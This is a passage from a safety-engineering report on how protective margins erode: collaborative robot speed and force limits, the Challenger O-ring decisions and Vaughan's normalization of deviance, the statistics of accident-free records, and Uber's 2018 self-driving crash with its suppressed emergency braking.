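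The integrator then enters the robot's tool and the weight of its load into the controller. Many cobots estimate contact force from the effort of their motors, so a wrong weight can distort the estimate. Next, the integrator configures the safety settings, which include maximum speed and force, the space the arm may enter and how far it may travel while stopping. Part 1 lists separate functions for limiting stopping time and stopping distance, and has an annex on measuring both. Measuring a real stop would reveal an overstated braking deceleration.

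Finally, the integrator checks the result. Part 2 has one clause on verifying the settings of safety functions and another on biomechanical limits, which cap the force and pressure on a person's body. Annexes cover these limits and the validation of force-limited applications. The standard distinguishes quasi-static contact, where the robot traps a body part against something and the force can last, from transient contact, where it bumps into someone who can recoil.

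A simple model shows how a force limit becomes a speed limit for a bump. Treat the body's soft tissue as a spring with stiffness k. Let v be the speed at which the robot and the body part approach each other, and μ their combined effective mass, which is m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂) for masses m₁ and m₂. At the moment of greatest compression, the energy of the approach, ½μv², has gone into the spring, which then holds F²/(2k). Setting the two equal gives the peak force:

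F = v√(kμ)

Suppose the moving part of the robot has a mass of 12 kg, the worker's forearm has a mass of 3 kg and the spring constant k is 40,000 newtons per metre. The combined mass is then 2.4 kg, and the peak force is about 77 newtons at 250 mm/s, 155 newtons at 500 mm/s and 310 newtons at 1,000 mm/s. If the limit for the forearm were 160 newtons, the integrator could justify a speed of about 500 mm/s, but not 1,000 mm/s.

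The model leaves out the force the motors add during contact, and its results are sensitive to the stiffness k. If k is twice as large, as it might be over bone, the force at 500 mm/s rises to 219 newtons, which exceeds the limit. The pressure also depends on the contact area. A force of 155 newtons produces 15.5 newtons per square centimetre on a pad of 10 square centimetres, but 155 on a bracket edge of one square centimetre. Replacing the pad with the bracket therefore makes the robot more dangerous even if its settings stay the same.

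This is why integrators measure contacts instead of relying on calculation, and why the work takes so much effort. Experts interviewed by Fraunhofer IPA said that safety compliance for fenceless applications can take more than 20% of the engineering effort in large companies. Among survey participants, 83% wanted tools that estimate force and pressure accurately during design. Every later change to the robot means repeating some of that work, which gives a busy factory a reason to skip it.

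### Who can change the settings

A password is the obvious way to protect a robot's safety settings, but the rule that commentators describe most often covers the choice of operating mode, such as teaching the robot by hand or letting it run automatically. According to *ISO 10218-1:2025 Robots and Robotic Devices Safety*, a guide from the American standards body ANSI, a robot should have a mode selector that locks in each position, for example with a removable key, or another means of restricting functions, such as access codes. Locking the selector does not by itself protect the speed and force limits that apply within a mode. Both parts of ISO 10218 cover the setting of safety functions under a separate heading, "Parameterization of safety functions".

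How well a code protects the safety settings depends on the judgement of whoever holds it. If the integrator keeps it, the factory has to ask for each change, wait and probably pay. A production manager who has the code can raise the robot's speed and has a reason to, because their output depends on it. A safety officer has less reason to raise the limit but may not be on site when a line falls behind during the night shift. There seem to be no figures on which arrangement is most common.

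Sometimes a factory builds its own robot cell, without an outside integrator, and sets its own limits. Part 2 allows this, since users can take on any of the other roles. An outside integrator also has an interest in speed, because the customer usually expects the robot to reach an agreed output. But that interest shrinks once the customer has paid, whereas the factory gains from a faster robot every day.

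### What a slow robot costs over a shift

Suppose a robot picks up a part, carries it one metre, puts it down and returns. Gripping and placing take six seconds per cycle, and the robot speeds up and brakes at a = 2 m/s². A move of distance d at top speed v then takes d/v + v/a seconds. The table gives the output over 7.5 hours of running time and the peak force from the forearm example. All the numbers are illustrative.

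| Top speed | One-metre move | Full cycle | Parts per shift | Peak force in a bump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 mm/s | 4.1 s | 14.25 s | 1,894 | 77 N |
| 500 mm/s | 2.25 s | 10.5 s | 2,571 | 155 N |
| 1 m/s | 1.5 s | 9 s | 3,000 | 310 N |

Quadrupling the speed from 250 mm/s to 1 m/s raises output by only 58%, because gripping takes as long as before and the faster arm spends more of each move speeding up and braking. Going from 250 to 500 mm/s yields 677 extra parts and adds 77 newtons to the force of the bump, while going on to 1 m/s yields another 429 parts and adds 155 newtons. The first step is therefore easy to defend as a modest compromise, and in this example it might even be the right choice.

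The gain is small when a person sets the pace. If each cycle included a minute of manual assembly instead of the six seconds of gripping, raising the speed from 250 mm/s to 1 m/s would increase output by only about 8%, from 395 parts to 428. A faster arm might therefore have made little difference to output in the 2016 screw-tightening job.

The incentive to raise a collaborative robot's speed limit is greatest where the worker only presses a button and walks away, because the robot's own speed then decides how much it produces. Where the robot and the worker really cooperate, the worker's pace limits output, so the speed limit reduces it little. The experts in *Collaborative or Simply Uncaged?* described most applications as the kind where the worker starts the robot and leaves. People are also rarely near such a robot, so a strict limit looks pointless, though it matters when someone leans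 in to clear a jam.

### Running slowly, raising the limit or fencing the robot

A factory that finds its cobot too slow can accept the slow cycle, raise the limit, or put up a fence or scanner and run the robot fast. Accepting the slow cycle makes sense when a person sets the pace or when the robot has spare hours overnight. Otherwise the factory loses output on every shift. In Fraunhofer IPA's survey, the challenges participants expected with these robots included meeting the desired cycle time. Of the 50 people who answered a question about risk assessment, 66% reported problems with process and integration, a category that includes balancing safety against performance.

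Raising the limit can be legitimate, because the first limit may have been stricter than the application needed. Robotiq's *Is Safety a Barrier to Widespread Collaborative Robot Adoption?* describes cobot limits as simply defined and therefore conservative, and predicts that the industry will improve them by fitting them to specific tasks. It also cites Esben Østergaard, a co-founder of Universal Robots, for the view that strict limits help adoption at this stage. Robotiq sells equipment for cobots and would benefit from faster ones, but the forearm example suggests that some limits are indeed stricter than necessary. An integrator who chose 250 mm/s out of caution could double the speed there and stay within the limit.

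Østergaard's explanation still gives reason to doubt that those limits will last. If they are strict partly to win the trust of new customers, the commercial reason for strictness weakens as customers get used to the robots. Some of the pressure to loosen them also comes from safety experts. Fraunhofer IPA's interviewees wanted risk assessments to concentrate on likely human behaviour rather than theoretical scenarios. This could remove needless restrictions on an arm that repeats one program, but limits on a robot whose planner might misbehave are there to guard against unlikely scenarios.

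A fence allows the robot to run at full speed. If a worker enters the cell 40 times a shift and the robot stops for 30 seconds each time, it loses 20 minutes, or about 133 parts. It still makes 2,867 parts, compared with 1,894 at 250 mm/s without a fence. But the factory loses floor space and the freedom to move the robot around. Kraus (2019), in a presentation for Fraunhofer IPA, listed the elimination of the safety fence among the benefits of collaboration, and safety planning and certification among the burdens that slowed its spread. A buyer who ends up fencing a cobot might have done better with a conventional arm, although a cobot may still be cheaper or easier to program.

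A fence also needs a gate with an interlock. A worker who clears jams 40 times a shift has the same reason to defeat the interlock as the lathe operators in the German surveys, and the robot behind the gate now runs at 1 m/s.

A scanner removes the need for a gate. If it let the robot run at 1 m/s while the area was clear and held it to 250 mm/s while someone was near, output would fall only to about 2,890 parts with a person present for 10% of the shift, and to about 2,340 with someone present for 60%. This may be why scanners and light curtains are so common in the Fraunhofer survey, though the calculation assumes that the scanner never mistakes a passing trolley for a person. In free-text answers to the same survey, 22% of experts asked for sensors that could tell people from objects.

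### Lawful reconfiguration and defeat

A factory's cobot might run at 250 mm/s when the factory accepts it and at 500 mm/s a year later. The change is lawful reconfiguration if the integrator came back, repeated the risk assessment for the faster program, measured the contact forces and updated the instructions. It is defeat if a shift leader, in breach of the instructions, used a borrowed code to enter the new speed without measuring anything. The speed setting is the same in both cases, so an inspector can tell them apart only from the records. The danger to the worker is also the same if the measurements would have come out well.

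Under the 2025 standard, a validation covers one application, with a particular speed, tool and workpiece. When one of these changes, the integrator, or whoever has taken over that role, needs to reassess the risks it affects and check the new settings and contact forces. A new gripper pad may change the pressure on a worker's hand without changing the stopping distance, while a faster program is likely to change both. Part 2 covers operation and maintenance as well as installation, and it lists settings, functional safety and remote interventions among the contents of the instruction handbook. Remote changes therefore belong in the same records as changes made at the machine.

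The integrator's duty starts before anyone changes a setting. The standard covers hazards from intended use and from specified misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee. When changing one setting can add hundreds of parts a shift, it is hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the change. A careful integrator would look for that incentive in advance, as IFA's matrix helps people do for guards, and might install a scanner at the start so that nobody needs to change the limit.

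Software may soon change some safety settings without human involvement. In Fraunhofer IPA's survey, 44% saw high potential in using artificial intelligence for "adaptive safety configurations". The survey does not define the phrase, but a system that relaxed limits whenever it classified the area as safe would make loosening routine. The Machinery Regulation's limits on machines that modify their own settings would partly prevent this.

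There seems to be no published case of a factory or integrator improperly raising a cobot's limits after acceptance. This is weak evidence that it does not happen, because inspectors can easily overlook an altered setting when a cobot running at twice its validated speed appears to be working normally. If the cobot injures someone, the accident report may record its speed but not the speed set at acceptance.

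Integrators could easily track changes to a robot's safety limits by saving a copy of the settings on the day of acceptance and comparing it with the current settings at the yearly service. They would count how many limits had moved, in which direction, and how many of the changes came with a new measurement.

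## The Challenger O-rings: how a safety margin erodes without an accident

A yearly comparison of a robot's settings would show which limits had moved, but someone would still have to judge whether each move was safe. The American space shuttle programme shows how that judgement can go wrong even when engineers measure and record damage. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its seven crew. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated, traced the loss to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where rubber seals failed to hold back burning gas. NASA had kept flying shuttles even though such seals had been suffering damage for more than four years.

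### From no damage to expected damage

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, called a field joint, with the second ring as a backup for the first. Putty shielded the rings from the heat. A similar joint held the nozzle. According to the Presidential Commission, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the original standard was zero damage.

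A test in 1977 showed that the field joint opened under pressure when it should have closed, so the backup ring could lose contact. NASA engineers objected to the design in writing in 1978 and 1979. In December 1982 NASA formally stopped treating the backup as dependable, and three months later it waived its requirement for a backup, less than a week before the sixth flight. Several managers still assumed that the backup would nearly always work.

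| Flight | Damage to the rings | Why NASA kept flying |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) of erosion on a primary ring in a field joint | Managers did not raise it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| 10th, February 1984 | Up to 0.05 inches on a field-joint ring, plus a damaged nozzle ring | Calculated maximum of 0.090 inches; a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in a laboratory |
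| 15th, January 1985 | Hot gas past the primary rings of two field joints; first heat damage to a backup ring | Short exposure to the gas, and a backup ring |
| 17th, April 1985 | 0.171 inches on a nozzle ring that never sealed; 0.032 inches on its backup | Engineers blamed a leak test at too low a pressure and raised the pressure |

The decisive change came after the tenth flight, when Thiokol compared a calculated maximum erosion of 0.090 inches with a laboratory result of 0.095 inches, a margin of about 5%. Damage that nobody had planned for now fell within a limit. Reviewers then compared each new case with that limit and with earlier flights, instead of with the original expectation that the rings would stay untouched.

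A safety check was making the damage more common. Technicians tested the joints for leaks by forcing air between the two rings. Higher pressure kept the putty from masking a faulty ring, but it also blew holes in the putty, and hot gas later reached the rings through those holes. As the test pressure in the nozzle joint rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. The commission's table of all flights lists damage or heat effects in field or nozzle joints on two of the first nine flights and on twelve of the next fifteen.

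The seventeenth flight should have discredited the calculation, since the erosion was nearly twice the supposed maximum. The calculation had assumed that the primary ring would seal, and on this flight it did not. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that the failed analysis of the nozzle joint should also have cast doubt on the analysis of the field joint. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, imposed a "launch constraint", which required reviewers to address the problem before each flight, but he then waived it for the next six flights.

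On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold could stiffen the O-rings, but managers at Thiokol and NASA rejected their call for a delay, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The managers had looked only at flights with damaged rings, whose temperatures showed no pattern. When the Presidential Commission included the undamaged flights, it found that damage was more common in the cold. Field joints were damaged on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be less than a 1% chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones, although the commission chose its dividing line after seeing the data. Challenger's joints were at 31°F (−1°C).

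### Vaughan's normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident as a case of misconduct, but in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996) she argued that NASA's staff had come to accept evidence of danger as normal. In *Risk in the rules*, a Times Higher Education article, she explained that insiders can come to accept behaviour as normal even when outsiders see it as objectively deviant. She later said that NASA accepted one O-ring anomaly, then more and more, until flying with damaged rings was routine.

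Vaughan repeatedly found the same five steps: a sign of danger, an official acknowledgement of it, a review of the evidence, an official decision to accept the risk, and a launch. A successful launch made that decision a precedent, so the next review started from the standard the last one had set. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, called the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

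She gave three causes. The first, which she called the production of culture, was that these repeated decisions built a shared belief that the risk was acceptable. The second, the culture of production, was the wider setting, in which engineers and managers regarded compromises between cost, schedule and safety as an ordinary part of the job. One booster manager told her that he spent far more time on the parachutes, because a booster that sank was expensive, whereas eroded rings had no serious economic consequences. The third, structural secrecy, was that the organisation's layers obscured the problem without anyone having to conceal it. Thick packages of engineering charts and day-long arguments had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the top review.

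### Rasmussen's boundary of safe operation

Vaughan's account explains why each step felt reasonable. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, focused on the pressures that push people in one direction. His paper *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes people at work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. The firm fails economically if they cross the first, the workload becomes unacceptable if they cross the second, and the work becomes unsafe if they cross the third. Managers press for efficiency and workers look for ways to save effort, and both pressures push practice towards the safety boundary. Small everyday variations, which he compared to the random motion of gas molecules, let people discover easier and cheaper ways of working.

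In Rasmussen's model, safety can erode without anyone wanting less of it. He argued that accidents such as the Chernobyl explosion and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge came from a gradual drift toward unsafe practice under pressure to cut costs, not from a coincidence of unrelated mistakes. He also argued that layers of protection tend to decay, because a breach of one layer has no visible effect while the others hold. The O-rings fit this pattern well. On the seventeenth flight the primary ring failed completely, but the backup held and the shuttle returned safely. Cutting the margin of a robot's safety filter can go unnoticed in the same way.

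Rasmussen was sceptical of just widening margins, because people adapt to them. Safety campaigns can counter this, but only while someone keeps them going. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise near it, and suggested that working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding an excessive margin that decays unpredictably. This is a serious argument against a very strict filter, since a margin of 0.6 m that a site soon cuts to 0.2 m protects people less than a margin of 0.4 m that the site keeps. However, Rasmussen's remedy depends on people seeing the boundary, and a robot could display its stopping distance but not its planner's hidden faults.

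The model gives the direction of drift but not its speed, so it cannot predict when, or whether, a particular workplace will reach the boundary. The abstract of a 1989 World Bank workshop described "high reliability organizations" that had adapted to working safely close to the boundary, which suggests that drift is a strong tendency but not inevitable.

### Hindsight, production pressure and an overused term

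Anyone who knows how Challenger's flight ended will read the earlier memos as obvious warnings. Vaughan criticized the commission for the same hindsight. Of the fifteen working engineers who took part in the teleconference on the eve of the launch, the commission called only the seven who had opposed launching. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that she relied first on documents from the time because hindsight would distort later interviews. In those documents, damage alternated with apparent fixes and clean flights, so the signals looked mixed.

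But some warnings were plain at the time. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote that a field joint might fail in the same way as the nozzle joint, and that the result would be a catastrophe with loss of life. Vaughan replied that "catastrophe" was a formal category that also applied to more than 700 other shuttle parts. That explains his choice of word, but in the same memo he described his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is hard to read as bureaucratic routine.

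A simpler explanation is that managers knowingly gambled to keep to the schedule. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Presidential Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette, because each safe return made people think the next flight was less risky. Vaughan answered that managers and engineers had made these decisions together, after analysis, and that the engineers who opposed the last launch had themselves judged the earlier damage acceptable in charts they prepared. Granting a waiver followed the rules, since a waiver was an exception signed after an extra review.

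Vaughan's evidence counts strongly against a conscious gamble, but much less against production pressure. A rule that lets one manager both impose a launch constraint and waive it six times does little to slow a busy launch schedule. The commission also found that nobody had reported the constraint to the next level of management, even though NASA required it. When the commission's chairman asked Brian Russell of Thiokol why he had recommended closing the O-ring problem while work on it continued, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Pressure probably explains why the standard kept loosening, and Vaughan's account explains why so many competent people felt they were doing sound engineering.

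Before Vaughan's book, the dominant explanation for the launch decision was groupthink, in which members of a group suppress their doubts to preserve agreement, according to the magazine Astronomy. Groupthink does not fit well with the heated argument on the eve of the launch. Boisjoly objected to Vaughan's explanation too, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." If culture and structure produced the decision, it is harder to say what any one person should have done differently.

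Other writers have since stretched the term. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* (2017) illustrates it with a driver who gets used to checking a phone, and Patient Safety Learning's *Diane Vaughan's theory of the normalisation of deviance* applies it to people who exceed their own elementary safety rules. The driver knows the rule, as does a lathe operator who defeats an interlock while a manager looks away, whereas NASA's engineers mostly believed they were complying. Stricter enforcement might stop the lathe operator, but it would have done little at NASA, where the standard itself changed through official reviews. The closest robot equivalent to NASA's case is a safety margin that shrinks in small steps, each with its own risk assessment and signature.

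The concept proved useful again at NASA in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) reported that foam had struck the shuttle on every mission and that NASA had repeatedly classed this as an acceptable risk. But two disasters at one agency do not show how often accepted anomalies lead to accidents. Vaughan also found "acceptable risk" on the charts for other shuttle components, so a reviewer could not have used the phrase alone to predict which part would fail.

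### Why uneventful use teaches little

Feynman's objection to relying on past luck has a simple statistical form. Suppose that each run of a machine has the same small probability p of a dangerous failure, independently of the others. The probability of n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%, because with any higher failure rate so clean a record would be even less likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

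p ≈ 3/n

Before Challenger, 24 shuttle flights had returned safely. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 12.5% on the chance of losing a shuttle per flight, and the exact calculation gives 11.7%, so the record could not rule out a loss rate of about one flight in nine. After 1,000 robot shifts without a dangerous failure, the upper bound is 0.3% per shift, or one dangerous failure in 333 shifts. At three shifts a day, that would be one about every 16 weeks. The true rate may be far lower, but those shifts alone are not enough to show it.

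The rule also assumes that the next run will resemble the earlier ones. Challenger's joints were 22°F colder than those of any previous flight, so the 24 successes were weak evidence of how the rings would behave that morning. A robot's past record is likewise weaker evidence after its planner or task changes. A thousand shifts without an accident at a margin of 0.6 m are evidence about the planner and the filter working together at that margin, and the filter may have prevented accidents during those shifts.

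Near misses provide much more information than accidents. No shuttle was lost in the 24 flights before Challenger, but 14 of them had damage or heat effects in a field or nozzle joint. The equivalent for a robot is a log of the commands that the filter changed or blocked, provided that someone separates the dangerous commands from the harmless ones.

Suppose that a planner issues a dangerous command once in 100,000 shifts. A site with 1,000 shifts of experience has about a 99% chance of having seen none. Among 10,000 such sites, about 100 would have seen one, and roughly 9,900 could truthfully report that their filter had never prevented an injury. If sites loosened their filters because nothing had happened yet, the hundred or so that later needed them would have loosened theirs too, since nobody can tell in advance which sites those will be.

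The larger total does not by itself prove that the strict filter is worth having, because 10,000 sites also lose 10,000 times as much output as one. But a fleet can establish the failure rate much sooner. Showing with 95% confidence that dangerous commands occur less than once in 100,000 shifts takes about 300,000 shifts without one. A single site running three shifts a day would need 274 years, while 10,000 such sites would need ten days.

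A site that finds its filter too strict may still be right about how much output it loses. If the robot makes 20 nuisance stops a shift, the site has recorded 20,000 of them after 1,000 shifts and can measure the lost output precisely. That loss is a good reason to ask for a better sensor or a different layout, but the absence of accidents is a poor reason to cut the margin. That decision should rest on records pooled across sites that run the same planner at the same settings. Sites also need to report their settings accurately, because if some have quietly cut their margin from 0.6 m to 0.2 m, their shifts will be wrongly counted as evidence about the 0.6 m margin.

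## Uber's test car of 2018: emergency braking held back to avoid false alarms

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 sport utility vehicle to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors and driving software. Uber's engineers held back the car's emergency braking on purpose because the software raised too many false alarms, whereas NASA slid into normalization of deviance over years of reviews. The engineers relied on the person in the driver's seat to brake instead.

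### What the software did in an emergency

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The software normally slowed and steered gently. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 m/s² or a jerk of more than 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. Police tests found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, harder than the software's limit.

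When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the hazard was still there after the second had passed, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that could avoid the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

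The software can seldom have braked fully in a real emergency. By definition, an emergency already needed harder braking than the limits allowed. At 43 mph (69 km/h), the car travelled another 19 m during the second when braking was suppressed, so an obstacle that stayed in the road would then need even harder braking. The software could brake fully only if the hazard had moved or its first estimate had been wrong.

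The NTSB's preliminary report, quoted by KQED, described the design more bluntly, stating that Uber had not enabled emergency braking under computer control or designed the system to alert the operator. Citing the same report, Fortune (2018) wrote that the car detected the need to brake 1.3 seconds before impact, which the final report changed to 1.2.

### False alarms and the wish for a smooth ride

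Uber told the NTSB that it suppressed braking because the software might detect hazards that did not exist and make the car brake or swerve violently. It had reason to worry, since internal figures for one week in March 2017, reported by CityLab (2018), showed that cars on one loop in Tempe averaged 0.67 miles without human intervention. Engineers told Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees and read internal emails, that the software sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for moving objects. Uber denied that its cars stopped for shadows.

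A needless hard stop can also cause a crash, because the driver behind may not react in time. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB did not say how many of these followed sudden braking, and rear-end collisions are common among ordinary cars too.

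Business Insider reported that in November 2017 several engineers announced by email that they were suppressing emergency actions. They argued that such actions were risky if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not attentive. The engineers assumed that the operator might be too slow to correct a false alarm, yet the resulting design depended on the same operator being quick enough in a real emergency.

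The decision depended largely on how often the software raised false alarms and how reliably operators caught real emergencies. Suppose the software detected 200 false emergencies for every real one, and one needless hard stop in 100 led to a rear-end collision. Holding back the braking would prevent two rear-end collisions for every real emergency in which the car failed to brake. That might be reasonable if operators caught nearly all the real emergencies, but it would be terrible if they missed many, because hitting a pedestrian at 40 mph is far more likely to kill than a typical rear-end collision. The NTSB's final report gives no false-alarm rate, and Uber rarely checked whether its operators were paying attention.

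Comfort may have been a second motive. Two days before the engineers' email, Uber's product team had asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a planned year-end demonstration. Matousek and Bort reported in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that Uber turned off emergency braking partly to impress its new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a test ride. The evidence for this motive is insiders' accounts and the timing, whereas the engineers gave safety as the reason in their email. The two motives are hard to separate because a false alarm both endangers passengers and spoils the ride.

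Companies also had an incentive to loosen safety controls because of how they measured progress. Uber later conceded that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives", according to Business Insider. The industry had treated miles driven without human help as a sign of a better car, which could discourage operators from taking control. The NTSB noted a similar criticism of California's rule that developers report how often their systems disengage. A developer could improve its figures by letting the software keep driving when it should hand over control.

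### Why Volvo's own emergency braking was off

The XC90 came with a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both worked when a person drove the car but switched off whenever Uber's software took over. Volvo had given Uber the access it needed to do this.

Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for disabling Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, and neither concerned false alarms. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for which system's braking commands to follow if it received both.

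Switching off the Volvo system removed a safeguard that did not depend on Uber's software. Uber's emergency braking relied on the same software that identified objects and predicted their movements, so it could not act until that software recognised the danger. Uber broke no federal safety standard, because the government did not require cars to have the Volvo functions. Arizona also had no special requirements for developers who tested with a person in the car.

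### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph on a dry, lit road when its radar first detected Herzberg, who was crossing about 116 m from the nearest crosswalk. The recorded data show how the software interpreted her from then on.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
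| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between not moving and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; plans to steer around it |
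| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds; gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

The software tracked Herzberg almost continuously but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, and operators told the NTSB that they encountered them routinely.

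The car slowed slightly before the alert because of a planned right turn, not because of Herzberg. The operator did not brake until 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### How much speed the lost second could have removed

The NTSB did not publish an estimate of the effect that braking would have had if the system had not suppressed it for one second. The figures below are this report's own calculations from the recorded speeds.

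At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was moving at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s). Braking at 7 m/s² for one second would remove 7 m/s, or 15.7 mph. But the software also limited jerk, the rate at which braking could increase, to 5 m/s³, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to 7 m/s². Until braking reaches its maximum, the speed removed in time t is ½jt², where j is the jerk limit. In one second at 5 m/s³, that is 2.5 m/s, or 5.6 mph.

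Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22.3 m from the point of impact when suppression began. The last column of the table is calculated from that distance, on the assumption that the braking continued until the car reached the point of impact.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed removed in the lost second | Speed after that second | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|---|---|
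| What happened | 2.7 mph | 40.5 mph | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit 5 m/s³ | 5.6 mph | 37.6 mph | About 35 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once, no jerk limit | 15.7 mph | 27.5 mph | About 18 mph |

The jerk limit would therefore have cancelled almost two thirds of the benefit of braking during that second. Removing action suppression alone would have helped only modestly. The calculation assumes that the brakes responded instantly and leaves out the gentle slowing already under way for the turn. Including that slowing would raise the 5.6 mph figure to about 8 mph.

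Without the jerk limit, the car would also have reached Herzberg's path about 0.4 seconds later, giving her time to walk about another half-metre. Stopping within 22.3 m would have required braking at about 8.4 m/s², more than the software allowed but slightly less than the car could manage on that road. In practice, a brake delay of a tenth of a second would have used up that margin.

When suppression ended, only 0.2 seconds remained before impact, so the rule against braking merely to soften a collision made little difference. Even braking at the full 7 m/s² could have slowed the car by only about 3 mph in that time.

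### Volvo's 20 simulations

Volvo simulated how its own system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle based on the video. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before. If the driver did not react, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

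The simulations assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the system's stated limit for pedestrians. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran a closed-course test with the same model at the same speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Volvo's system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

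### The operator as a substitute for the brakes

Uber expected its operators to keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. Until the autumn of 2017 each car also carried a second person, who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator with a tablet, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. If Business Insider's dating of the email is right, within about two months Uber both removed the second person and made the remaining one responsible for emergency braking.

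On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. Camera footage shows that while the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes before the impact, she looked down 23 times. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but that is inconsistent with the tablet's records.

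The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react in time to prevent the crash. An earlier alert might not have been enough for a distracted driver. The operator began to steer about a second after she looked up, so if the car had alerted her when it began suppressing emergency braking, she might have responded only about 0.2 seconds before impact.

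The NTSB cited research showing that people monitor automation badly and are worse at noticing its failures when it seldom fails. It called this automation complacency, which investigators have also found among owners of partly automated cars. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Those trips were little evidence that the system was safe, but they may have persuaded her that she did not need to watch the road.

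Uber had evidence that some operators were not watching the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 who had broken its phone rule, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. It found them by checking in-car video, which it did infrequently and usually after a report of a possible violation, so there may have been more. Days before the crash, a manager in the unit emailed executives to warn them about safety, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018).

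Uber weakened a protective layer that raised too many false alarms and relied on a human operator instead, which replaced obvious errors with ones that were harder to notice. Everyone in the car notices when it brakes for nothing, but an operator who looks away causes no trouble until someone has to brake, and few supervisors were checking the video. A robot's owner could create the same problem by loosening a safety filter that stops the robot too often and asking a worker to watch the robot instead.

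### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was visually distracted by her personal phone throughout the trip. It listed three contributing factors at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of vehicle operators, and inadequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency. The board attributed all three to the group's inadequate safety culture. It also named as contributing factors the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

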